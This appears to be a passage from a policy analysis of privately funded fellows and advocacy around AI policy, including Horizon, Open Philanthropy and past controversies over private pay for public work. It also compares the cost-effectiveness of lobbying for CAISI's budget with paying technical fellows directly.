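Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Horizon's fellows would turn Congress's attention from bias, misinformation and privacy to speculative dangers. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder wants a particular policy. David Skaggs, a former chair of the House's outside ethics office, suspected that Open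 Philanthropy was using Horizon to disguise its role.

The article established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to suit the funder. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow had worked on licensing. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

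Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk and didn't send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The spokesman also argued that licensing would burden the richest companies most, because only they build the models it would cover.

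A document last updated in August 2022 weakens the denial about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

Zwetsloot also declined to tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Six weeks later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had provided launch grants and that Horizon now had to raise money widely. But Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, enough to cover more than four years at the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent body.

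The article seems to have done Horizon very little harm, since Horizon kept recruiting and placing fellows. Congress has considered an audit to gather more information about privately paid fellows, but not a ban. The audit clause, which the article may or may not have prompted, was in the bill by Young and Maria Cantwell. Both senators knew the programme at first hand. Young had hosted a Horizon fellow, and the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, had hired its fellow permanently.

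### The Washington Examiner's report

In November 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner attacked Horizon from another direction. In 2023 the critics had mostly feared that fellows would help the leading AI companies. The Examiner's concern was that they were advancing effective altruists' goals, above all export controls on advanced chips. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.)

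The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its main example was Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. While his office was hosting a fellow, it wrote letters with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

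This timing is suggestive, but many Republicans already wanted tighter controls on chips for China, so Banks may not have needed persuading. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed with one another about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### Company money for congressional fellows

AI companies have paid for congressional fellows too, and the reaction was much the same. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed with five senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had suggested the programme over dinner in July, and the fellows started in October.

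AAAS said the companies had no say in which fellows were chosen or where they went. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for the staff of the Banking Committee. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, was harsher about two other fellows, whom the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had advertised as "presented by" Google and Facebook. He thought that was probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

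But Graves also called outside fellowships the least bad option while Congress refuses to pay for its own experts. Senator Ron Wyden hosted one of the six fellows, and an aide said Wyden would prefer more money for permanent staff, which would reduce the need for fellows. The people who use these programmes often share the critics' discomfort but keep using them because they have no other experts to ask.

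### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office. More than a dozen of the office's roughly 140 staff had ties to Schmidt. He had investments in AI companies, and the office advised the president on AI. The office's general counsel had raised ethical objections.

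One person left as a result: Tom Kalil, a senior executive at Schmidt Futures. He had been advising the office without government pay while on Schmidt's payroll, and he gave up the role after four months when officials complained. But the wider practice continued, and in December 2022 Politico found that Schmidt was helping to fund more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration through the Federation of American Scientists. A year later, Bordelon reported that Schmidt Futures and the Federation were still paying for technology staff at the White House and in agencies.

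### Lawyers for state attorneys general

In 2017 New York University's law school opened a centre to support state attorneys general on energy and the environment, with nearly $6 million from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. The university paid experienced lawyers, and the attorneys general appointed them as special assistants and directed their work. To get a lawyer, an office had to show it was committed to advancing "progressive" legal positions on climate and energy. Democrats ran the offices that took part.

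The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, obtained the applications through public records requests and published them in 2018. Critics argued that a private donor was paying to use the power to prosecute. In 2019 Virginia's Republican legislature added a sentence to the state budget that allowed the attorney general's lawyers to be paid only from state appropriations. This closed the programme to Virginia's Democratic attorney general. Other states stayed in the programme, and its lawyers worked on Minnesota's 2020 climate lawsuit against ExxonMobil. Critics of that lawsuit still cite the funding.

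The objection is stronger against donor-funded lawyers than against Horizon, because these lawyers use the state's coercive power when they sue companies in its name, and because the donor's programme selected offices by their political position. An engineer at CAISI cannot punish a company, but could still find the flaw that leads officials to restrict its model.

### The 2020 election grants

During the pandemic, election offices had to handle extra postal votes and provide protective equipment for the 2020 election, with too few poll workers. Congress provided $400 million in March, and Zuckerberg and Chan then gave roughly the same amount. About $350 million of their money went to the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit that made grants to nearly 2,500 election offices in 49 states. Most of the rest went to state officials to inform voters.

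Any local election office could apply, and the donors announced their gifts. But some of the biggest grants went to large cities, which mostly vote for Democrats. Five Wisconsin cities shared $6.3 million in the first round. Many Republicans concluded that Zuckerberg had paid to raise Democratic turnout.

The legal challenges failed, and in 2022 the Federal Election Commission unanimously dismissed complaints about the grants. In a 2024 article, Apoorva Lal and Daniel Thompson compared counties with and without grants and found no substantial advantage to Democrats. But by 2024, 28 states had banned, limited or regulated private election funding, most of them under Republican legislatures, and Wisconsin's voters had put a ban in the state constitution. Zuckerberg said he would not make such gifts again.

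The backlash did bring some public money. A 2022 Pennsylvania law banned private election grants and gave counties $45 million a year to run elections. Most states with bans did not commit comparable funding, so their election offices lost a possible source of money for the next emergency.

### Charges against AI advocacy groups

Advocates of AI safety have faced some of the same accusations as the fellowships. In the most specific example, Politico reported in 2023 that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had emailed a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI that April and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND said the plan was an unfinished draft and that funders didn't influence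 its conclusions.

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name after several AI leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused organisations linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

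The attacks on effective altruism don't seem to have swayed the public. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. But a CAISI budget depends on a few officials and appropriators, and some of those officials now use the movement's name as an insult.

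A second accusation is that safety groups serve Anthropic. Crozier (2026) made this accusation in a Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The writer Kevin Bass made a version of it in a post that drew nearly 5 million views within days. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the company's models. Protos reported his claims in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not check them.

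The financial link is partly real. Moskovitz has said that a foundation holds all his Anthropic shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Protos reports that the holding may be as much as 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for testing.

Moskovitz may gain nothing himself, but his philanthropy would have more to give away if Anthropic did well. The link may grow stronger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next large increase in safety funding to two AI companies' stock market listings. None of this shows that anyone altered an evaluation or a policy proposal.

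*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, goes further and alleges a planned campaign. Its evidence is mostly that people in different groups once worked together, had accounts on the same online forum or took money from the same funders. These ties show that the field is small and well connected, as most lobbying coalitions are, but not that the groups took orders from a donor.

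According to the Review, Anthropic ranks first among contributors to the campaign committee of Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the CAISI bill. (Such rankings count donations from a company's employees and political committees, because companies can't give to federal candidates directly.) Opponents could use this ranking against the bill, even though OpenAI and conservative groups also want CAISI to have more money.

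### Letters about foreign influence

In 2026 Republicans in Congress sent several letters alleging that China was paying for opposition to American AI. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai. The same month, three members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for evidence of foreign campaigns against data centres (*Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*).

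Six House members wrote to the acting attorney general in July (Office of Rep. Gooden (2026)). In September the chairmen of the Ways and Means Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote to ask the Treasury and the IRS to investigate. The chairmen alleged that Singham's network had moved $278 million to American advocacy groups through shell companies and a donor-advised fund. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell (2026)) and RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) both reported on the September letter.

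In their letters, Gooden and his colleagues mainly target the campaign against data centres and name no AI safety group. There was some foreign interference. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had produced material on American AI policy, some of it attacking data centres. But, as RedState acknowledges, OpenAI didn't describe ordinary opposition to data centres as foreign-directed.

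Two requests in the letters could still affect safety groups. Gooden and his colleagues want the Justice Department to examine whether any organisation that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. Many safety groups lobby on export controls, but they usually want tighter ones, whereas the letter's complaint is that Chinese and Russian state media oppose the controls. The second request, in the September letter, concerns whether donor-advised funds hid the source of foreign money. Donors commonly use such funds to give to AI policy groups, and a lawful American donor who uses one to stay anonymous may now attract suspicion.

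An earlier letter from Senator Ted Cruz, complaining about the UK-based Centre for the Governance of AI, was more closely related to AI safety. He wrote it before January 2025, while he was still the senior Republican on a Democratic-led committee. According to ICNL, he objected that the centre had helped to host a conference on AI safety in San Francisco and had sent the US government comments on AI policy. Many research groups do both. No charge seems to have followed, but answering such a complaint takes lawyers and time.

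House committees have subpoenaed three groups in Singham's network, so a hostile committee can impose a real burden. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so those committees' Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January, but the Justice Department and the IRS will still answer to Trump.

### Election spending by the AI industry

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections, which makes it politically riskier to support AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that donors including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future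 planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026, and Meta announced another $65 million for state contests.

Supporters of stricter rules responded with Public First, which aimed to raise $50 million and received a $20 million pledge from Anthropic. Its committees had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The technology critic Molly White told the station that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

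This spending is mostly about who regulates AI and how strictly. Leading the Future wants a single national approach, which is compatible with a well-funded federal testing office, and OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI more money. A campaign for CAISI's budget can avoid most of this fight if it stays separate from bills that regulate companies or override state laws. Charities can't support candidates, and a budget campaign would gain little from allying with a group that does.

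### Which features predict real damage?

CAISI's budget shows no sign of a backlash so far. The administration attacks effective altruism, yet it asked for more than twice the office's current funding, and the House science committee approved the CAISI bill unanimously. The clearest loss in AI was Collin Burns's removal as CAISI's director, reportedly over his past work for Anthropic. Neither a lobbying campaign nor a privately paid salary caused his removal.

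The table compares five cases of private pay for public work.

| Case | One dominant donor | Funding hard to trace | Donor had a policy interest | Partisan balance | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes | Nine Republican offices, six Democratic | None |
| AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Both parties | None |
| Schmidt and the White House | Yes | Yes | Yes | Democratic administration | One adviser left |
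| NYU and attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes | Democratic offices | Virginia barred it |
| 2020 election grants | Yes | No | Disputed | Open to all, but large sums to Democratic cities | Bans or limits in 28 states |

A dominant donor and a policy interest help to explain why reporters wrote about these programmes, but they don't explain the bans, since Horizon had both and kept its access to Congress. Hidden funding is an even weaker predictor of backlash, because the election grants were public from the start and drew the strongest backlash.

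The bans came where the party controlling the legislature believed the money helped the other party. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and all five are included because they made news. AAAS has placed fellows for half a century, nearly all without controversy.

If partisanship is the main danger, agency placements are at greater risk in 2027 than congressional ones. A hostile senator can refuse a fellow for one office, but the White House could tell every agency to stop taking fellows, without a new law. In a listing carried by Rutgers, Horizon says it has placed fellows at the Department of War, which posted the slogan against effective altruism.

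### Would the proposed safeguards help?

Disclosing donors takes little effort and would answer the charge that a programme is hiding its backers. Grantable lists a $6.5 million grant to Horizon in 2022 that came through a donor-advised fund, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Horizon could disclose more by asking the donors behind such gifts to let it publish their names.

But disclosure also gives critics material. The Examiner took its two examples of fellows working on export controls from profiles on Horizon's own website. Making accurate attacks easier is probably worthwhile for a programme meant to last, because disclosure also makes it harder to accuse the programme of concealment.

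Recusal is harder to apply. Under Stretton's rule, nobody paid by an AI safety funder could work on AI safety, which would defeat the purpose of the funding. A narrower rule could work, under which a fellow paid by a foundation with Anthropic shares would stay out of tests of Anthropic's models and decisions about the company. The conflict-of-interest law already covers the interests of the fellow and the fellow's employer, but apparently not those of a donor who funds the employer. The narrower rule would still severely limit a fellow's work at CAISI, where Anthropic's models are among the most important to test, so a donor with no stake in any AI company would be a better choice there.

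Pooled funding helps only if the donors want different things. The five companies behind the AAAS fellows were rivals, but all had an interest in light regulation. Horizon gave that programme another $150,000, and had received most of its own early money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. A pool can therefore look more varied than it is. TechCongress, the programme Bordelon treats most kindly, began with money from LinkedIn's co-founder but later refused corporate gifts and turned to foundations with no AI business. It also distrusts applicants who want to work only on AI, so a donor who wants AI specialists would have to give up that aim.

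Bipartisan placement has the best record of limiting backlash. Horizon can cite the Examiner's count against any claim that it works for Democrats. The election grants show that a programme should also track how its money is divided, because equal access didn't help when the largest sums went to one side's cities. Horizon can't just set quotas, since fellows and offices choose each other, but it can recruit more conservatives. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says technical talent is especially scarce on the right. His organisation trains conservative staff in AI policy, and a donor could fund it alongside Horizon.

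Donors can't strike such a balance inside an agency, because one party runs the whole executive branch at a time. The nearest equivalent is to keep supporting the same work when the presidency passes to the other party. A donor who paid for testers at CAISI under one president and withdrew under the next would confirm the suspicion that the money was partisan.

Hiring permanent experts with public money would remove the objection to private pay. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks private fellowships do more good than harm, asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders when it could hire these people itself. It once did, through the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s. Graves estimates that a modern version would need closer to $100 million. Kosar says few politicians will argue for the money, because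 voters think Congress already has too many staff.

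## How do the two options compare per dollar?

Two million dollars would buy about seven person-years of work from experts placed in government, of which perhaps four would be useful and would not have happened otherwise. A $2 million campaign for the $17 million increase the White House has requested for CAISI would match that if it raised the increase's chance of passing by about 8 percentage points. If the campaign sought an extra $90 million instead, it would need to raise the chance by only 1.5 points, but nobody could tell afterwards whether it had. These results rest on several guesses, so the method of calculation matters more than the totals.

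### The estimate for a budget campaign

A campaign's expected leverage is:

*(rise in the chance of success × extra yearly budget × years it lasts × useful share) ÷ cost of the campaign*

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the campaign | $2 million | Assumed |
| Extra yearly budget | $17 million or $90 million | From $10 million to the White House's $27 million, or to Obernolte's $100 million |
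| Years it lasts | 3 | Assumed |
| Useful share | 60% | Assumed |
| Rise in the chance of success | Unknown | Worked out below |

A $17 million annual increase provides $51 million over three years, of which $30.6 million is useful. The campaign breaks even when each private dollar brings in one useful public dollar, so a $2 million campaign has to raise the chance of success by 2 ÷ 30.6, or about 6.5 percentage points. A $90 million annual increase provides $162 million of useful money over the same period, so the campaign breaks even at about 1.2 points.

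The 60 per cent is a guess, but the government's plan gives it some support. NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Counting all of the testing and none of the rest gives 69 per cent, which falls to 60 per cent if one post in eight stays empty.

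A stricter donor might count only published findings. NIST expects the increase to raise the number of published reports on frontier models from four to eight in 2027, from four to ten in 2028 and from five to twelve in 2029. That is 17 extra reports for about $48 million, or $2.8 million each. If the White House keeps its ban on publishing CAISI's reviews of models, the public may see none of them.

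The table shows how far the break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | $17 million increase | $90 million increase |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 60% useful | 6.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Useful share falls to 30% | 13.1 points | 2.5 points |
| The increase would have come a year later anyway | 19.6 points | 3.7 points |
| The increase lasts ten years | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |

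Campaigners tend to prefer the last row because Congress usually renews a budget line. But only the years of funding that the campaign itself adds should count. Because so many people now want CAISI to have more money, a successful campaign may only bring an increase forward by a year or two.

The $90 million campaign looks far better in every row, but a donor has reason to doubt that advantage because a larger request is harder to win. If the campaign's effect on the chance of success shrinks in proportion to the size of the request, the two campaigns are worth the same. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevents the CAISI bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million a year. An office that grew tenfold would struggle to spend the money well at first, so its useful share would probably start below 60 per cent.

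The cost is easier to change than the other inputs. A $200,000 study might supply the reliable figure that Obernolte lacked for his $100 million amendment. It would break even if it raised the chance of the $17 million increase by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When the White House already backs the increase

The White House's support makes the $17 million increase more likely to pass but reduces how much a campaign can add to its chances. Suppose the increase had a 20 per cent chance of passing without a campaign, and a campaign cut the chance of failure by a tenth. The chance of passing would rise by 8 percentage points, and the campaign's leverage would be 1.2. If White House support had already raised the chance to 70 per cent, the same campaign would add only 3 points, and its leverage would be less than 0.5.

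A campaign could instead try to win more than the president requested. Going from $27 million to $100 million would add $73 million a year, and the campaign would break even at about 1.5 points. The White House's support helps less here, because it has never endorsed a sum close to $100 million.

The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation is already asking for a budget increase, so a new donor needs to estimate what another $2 million would add to that effort, rather than what the whole effort is worth.

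The useful share also depends on where NIST finds the money. The House committee proposed a reduced total for NIST's laboratories, and unless Congress raises it, every dollar added to CAISI comes out of another laboratory programme. The White House's request would cut biotechnology by $20.4 million and cybersecurity by $4.5 million, although CAISI tests models for biological and cyber threats and could use expertise in both fields.

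If a donor values the lost laboratory work at 30 cents on the dollar, the useful share falls from 60 to 30 per cent and the campaign has to be twice as effective to break even. NIST could also accept a larger sum for CAISI and then assign it standards work that other NIST staff used to do. The rule against moving more than 5 per cent of a programme's money doesn't clearly prevent that, because no money would move.

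### Direct payment in the same units

Technical person-years are a better common measure than dollars, because paying staff directly adds people rather than public money. A technical person-year is a year's work by someone who can build, run or interpret tests of AI models.

A Horizon rapid response fellow at the upper end of the normal pay range costs about $287,000 a year, so $2 million pays for seven fellows for one year. If a third of them would have joined the government anyway, that leaves 4.7 additional person-years. If the fellows also lose a fifth of their time to security checks and settling in, about 3.7 useful technical person-years remain. Both fractions are assumptions, and the estimate holds only if the fellows do technical work at CAISI.

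We can use NIST's staffing plan to estimate how much staff time a successful campaign would fund. The requested increase would pay for 34 posts, of which 29 are technical on a generous count that includes IT specialists. Allowing for late starts in the first year, those 29 posts would supply about 80 technical person-years over three years. If 60 per cent of that time is useful, the total is 48 useful person-years. Each percentage point that a campaign adds to the chance of success therefore adds an expected half a useful person-year, approximately. The next table assumes that a $90 million increase would fund staff in the same proportion.

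| Use of $2 million | Assumed result | Expected useful technical person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | All fellows leave after a year | 3.7 |
| Direct payment | Half of the additional fellows stay two more years | 8.4 |
| Campaign for $17 million | Chance rises by 2 points | 1.0 |
| Campaign for $17 million | Chance rises by 8 points | 3.8 |
| Campaign for $90 million | Chance rises by 1 point | 2.5 |
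| Campaign for $90 million | Chance rises by 3 points | 7.6 |

The ranking depends mostly on how much the campaign changes the chance of success, which is also the input with the least evidence. The main study of Washington lobbying found that the better-funded side did not reliably win, and CAISI's supporters have asked for more money in every budget since 2025 without getting it. It is hard to justify assuming that another $2 million would add as much as 8 percentage points. A rise of 1 to 3 points seems more reasonable. In that range, direct payment clearly beats a campaign for the $17 million, but either option could come out ahead if the campaign is for $90 million.

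Retention matters almost as much. If half of the additional fellows stay for two more years on public salaries, the return on direct payment more than doubles. But they can stay only if CAISI has vacant posts, and on $10 million a year it has few. Some of those who stay would also take jobs that CAISI would otherwise have filled with somebody else.

Counting person-years also undervalues public money. NIST plans to spend about $550,000 of the increase for each technical post, above IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, because it would also pay for research contracts, equipment and outside services. Some of that money buys technical work from people who aren't in the staffing plan. If a donor divides the useful public money by IFP's figure instead, the $17 million increase buys 87 person-years rather than 48, and the campaign matches direct payment at about 4 points.

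However, not all person-years are equally valuable. NIST has budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each of the technical posts, and even the higher salary is just below the lowest pay of a rapid response fellow. If private pay attracts people who can find weaknesses that a typical recruit would miss, seven such fellows may be worth more than the table suggests.

Political interference reduces the value of a CAISI budget campaign and of CAISI fellows about equally, so it barely changes their ranking. But it strengthens the case for placing experts elsewhere, such as with a congressional committee that can demand CAISI's findings.

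### Allowing for backlash

The simplest way to allow for backlash against a campaign is to subtract the chance of backlash from the rise in the chance of success. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a campaign associated with effective altruism turns officials against a $17 million increase they would otherwise have delivered. The expected loss is about half a person-year. A campaign for $90 million could also put the $17 million increase at risk, so raising its chance of success by 1 percentage point would be worth 2.0 person-years instead of 2.5.

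Backlash against direct payment can hurt people the donor never funded. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the administration ends the placements halfway through, the donor expects to lose about 0.2 person-years. If the grant also makes a government-wide ban 1 point more likely, and a ban would end 40 person-years of other fellowships, that costs another 0.4. The total for direct payment falls from 3.7 to about 3.1. (Many of those other fellows work on policy rather than testing, so the units aren't quite the same.)

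These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be much larger to reverse the ranking. Each grant would have to raise the probability of a ban by about 9 percentage points before direct payment did more harm than good. Nothing that happened after Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* suggests that one more grant of this size carries so high a risk. A donor who planned to fund most of the outside experts at a single agency would have more reason to worry.

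Bad publicity may also reduce donations for advocacy, even when it doesn't change any legislator's vote. After the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, failed to raise enough money in 2025, one government-relations specialist suggested in an online discussion that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders might have made prominent donors wary of federal policy work.

### Does private money displace public money?

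Direct payment is worth less than it appears if the government spends less because donors spend more, which economists call crowding out. Becker and Lindsay's *Does the Government Free Ride?* (1994) found that governments gave American public colleges less when private donors gave more. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014) used nonprofits' tax returns and found strong evidence that government grants attract private donations, probably because a grant is a sign of quality. Its estimates also suggested that private donations displace some government grants, but they were too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

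A federal testing office isn't much like a college or a charity, so these results can only show what to watch for. If Congress cut CAISI's budget by 25 cents for every dollar that donors spent on fellows there, $2 million of placements would cost the office $500,000, which is nearly one technical person-year at NIST's rates. Appropriators probably wouldn't notice seven fellows now, but it would be easier if Congress passed the proposed audit of temporary fellows, which would show how many there are and who pays them.

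Privately funded fellows can also help attract public money. If they found a serious flaw in a new model, that would give CAISI's supporters a better argument for funding than a letter would. If the fellows' work raised the chance of the $17 million increase by 2 percentage points, it would add one expected person-year to the 3.7 they supplied directly.

Fellows in Congress might have a more direct effect. At least two of the four senators who backed the institute's first $10 million had ties to Horizon. In 2023, one Horizon fellow worked in Mike Rounds's office and another worked for the committee that Maria Cantwell chaired. But senators who care about AI are more likely to take an AI fellow and also more likely to ask for AI money, and there is no public evidence that either fellow worked on the request.

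Paying for congressional fellows in order to win a budget would damage the fellowship programme. Horizon tells the offices that host its fellows that it pursues no policy goals, and its access to both parties depends on those offices believing this. Donors should therefore treat any effect on budgets as a possible bonus, not as a reason to give.

Public money also makes private money more useful, so the two options partly support each other. Fellows need models to test, computing power to run the tests and permanent colleagues. Paying for seven testers therefore makes more sense at an office with $27 million than at one with $10 million.

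### What donors and advocates have argued

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, made the fullest public case for advocacy in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that the United States had about 200 AI governance researchers and 56 advocates, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He reasoned that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so each additional researcher adds less when there are few advocates to use the work.

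He had an interest in the outcome, since the first post in the series asked for donations to his own group. But his arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives, and the funders he criticised could respond to it.

Green-Lowe, however, compared advocacy with research, not with paying government staff. He thought technology fellowships were already good at placing people early in their careers. By his reasoning, a tester at CAISI is closer to an advocate than to a researcher, because the tester does the work that advocates want government to do.

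CAISI's budget is also an awkward example for Green-Lowe. In the one case where Congress came close to debating $100 million, the sponsor held back because he lacked a reliable estimate, and producing one is a researcher's job. Green-Lowe might reply that he objects to abstract research, and that he complained in one of his posts about good policies that nobody has worked out in detail. An estimate of what CAISI's duties would cost is the sort of research he wanted more of.

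He also argued that if a donor adds 30 per cent to a campaign's resources, the only reasonable prediction is that the campaign becomes more likely to succeed. That is probably true, but the increase could be 8 percentage points or a tenth of a point, and the whole comparison with direct payment depends on its size.

One critic disputed Green-Lowe's picture of a few safety advocates facing 299 lobbyists from four technology companies, pointing out that in 2024 lobbyists from a single firm had worked for both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. The objection is strong for CAISI's budget, because OpenAI wants the office to have more money. A campaign doesn't need to match the industry's lobbying budget when much of the industry supports its goal.

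Another supporter of advocacy concedes in a forum post that failed research usually just wastes money, while failed advocacy can make a subject partisan or lock in flawed regulation. The writer argues that funders should take that risk anyway, because very powerful AI could arrive within five years and many funders act as if it were decades away. The difference in risk also favours direct payment over advocacy, but less strongly, because paying for public work can backfire too, as the bans on private election grants show.

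Funders have published little about how they divide their money. Green-Lowe said that one large donor had tried to estimate how much good his group's proposed laws would do if they passed, which resembles the approach taken here. He sent a draft of his criticisms to five grantmakers, including Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and several corrected factual errors. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote that its strategy was "pretty bullish" on communications and advocacy, but that it had taken time to hire staff who understood those opportunities well enough to fund them. That suggests the funder lacked people to judge the grants rather than opposed making them.

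Advocacy may be worth funding before it seems likely to succeed, because policy may change slowly for long periods and then in short bursts. According to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI credited this view of policy change to Caleb Watney, who manages public policy at Coefficient Giving. If the view is right, a campaign's effect on the chance of success could be close to zero for two years and then jump after an incident. The donor would be paying to have a trusted group ready at that moment, and a single-year estimate would miss most of the value.

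Founders Pledge makes the opposite choice with Horizon, which it calls one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field. It argues that officials who understand the technology can avoid both too much regulation and too little. This is an advantage over lobbying because the donor doesn't have to know in advance which policy is right. But Founders Pledge publishes no cost-effectiveness estimate, and it compares Horizon with other ways to support talent rather than with a budget campaign.

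Some donors who favour advocacy want something very different from a bigger testing office. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), by an individual donor, argues that technical research probably won't make advanced AI safe in time, and so supports advocacy for rules that pause or slow its development. A larger CAISI budget would do little to bring about such rules. Someone who shares this view should set the useful share well below 60 per cent, and should probably discount CAISI fellows just as heavily.

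### Variance, speed and room for more money

Most campaigns change nothing, but a few change a great deal. A campaign that raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points leaves the result unchanged 19 times out of 20. A foundation that spent $40 million on 20 such campaigns would expect to change one outcome, but would have a 36 per cent chance of changing none even if the campaigns were independent. Campaigns for the same office aren't independent, since one hostile official could defeat them all.

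That shouldn't bother a large foundation with many other grants. It matters more to someone making a single gift, who also won't learn much from the result. With direct payment, the donor can find out within a year whether the fellows arrived, what they worked on and whether they stayed, and use that to decide on the next grant.

Direct payment is also faster. An expert who already works for an eligible university or nonprofit could start as soon as the agreement and security checks are complete. A lobbying campaign that began in January 2027 might still influence the overdue 2027 budget, but only if Congress passes another short stopgap. Otherwise it would target fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. MeriTalk reported that appropriators released their final agreement for fiscal 2026 more than three months into that fiscal year. With a similar delay, the new money would arrive in early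 2028 and most of the new staff later that year.

How much this matters depends on how the donor expects AI to develop. A donor who thinks a tester is worth twice as much in 2027 as in 2029 should roughly halve the campaign's total. One who expects the need for testing to keep growing for a decade has less reason to reduce the total, and might count more than three years of extra budget.

The new Congress makes the timing harder to judge. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are trying to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI. A group that spends January getting to know the wrong committee could waste much of its first year.

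CAISI can use only a limited amount of money from either option. NIST's AI programme has 93 posts, and CAISI has only some of them, so seven fellows would be a noticeable addition and 30 would overwhelm their supervisors. The limit is probably a few million dollars a year until CAISI's budget grows. Placements in Congress and other agencies could use more money, but they would supply fewer testers.

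Green-Lowe thought advocacy groups could use two or three times their budgets, because they were missing meetings with important politicians for lack of staff. He also warned that they would need multi-year funding commitments to recruit experienced lobbyists, who are reluctant to join a group that might close. His own group took all of 2024 to hire a team of ten. But he was describing the whole field of AI policy, and only a few dozen legislators and aides decide CAISI's budget. Once a good lobbyist has met all of them with a credible estimate, a second lobbyist would add much less.
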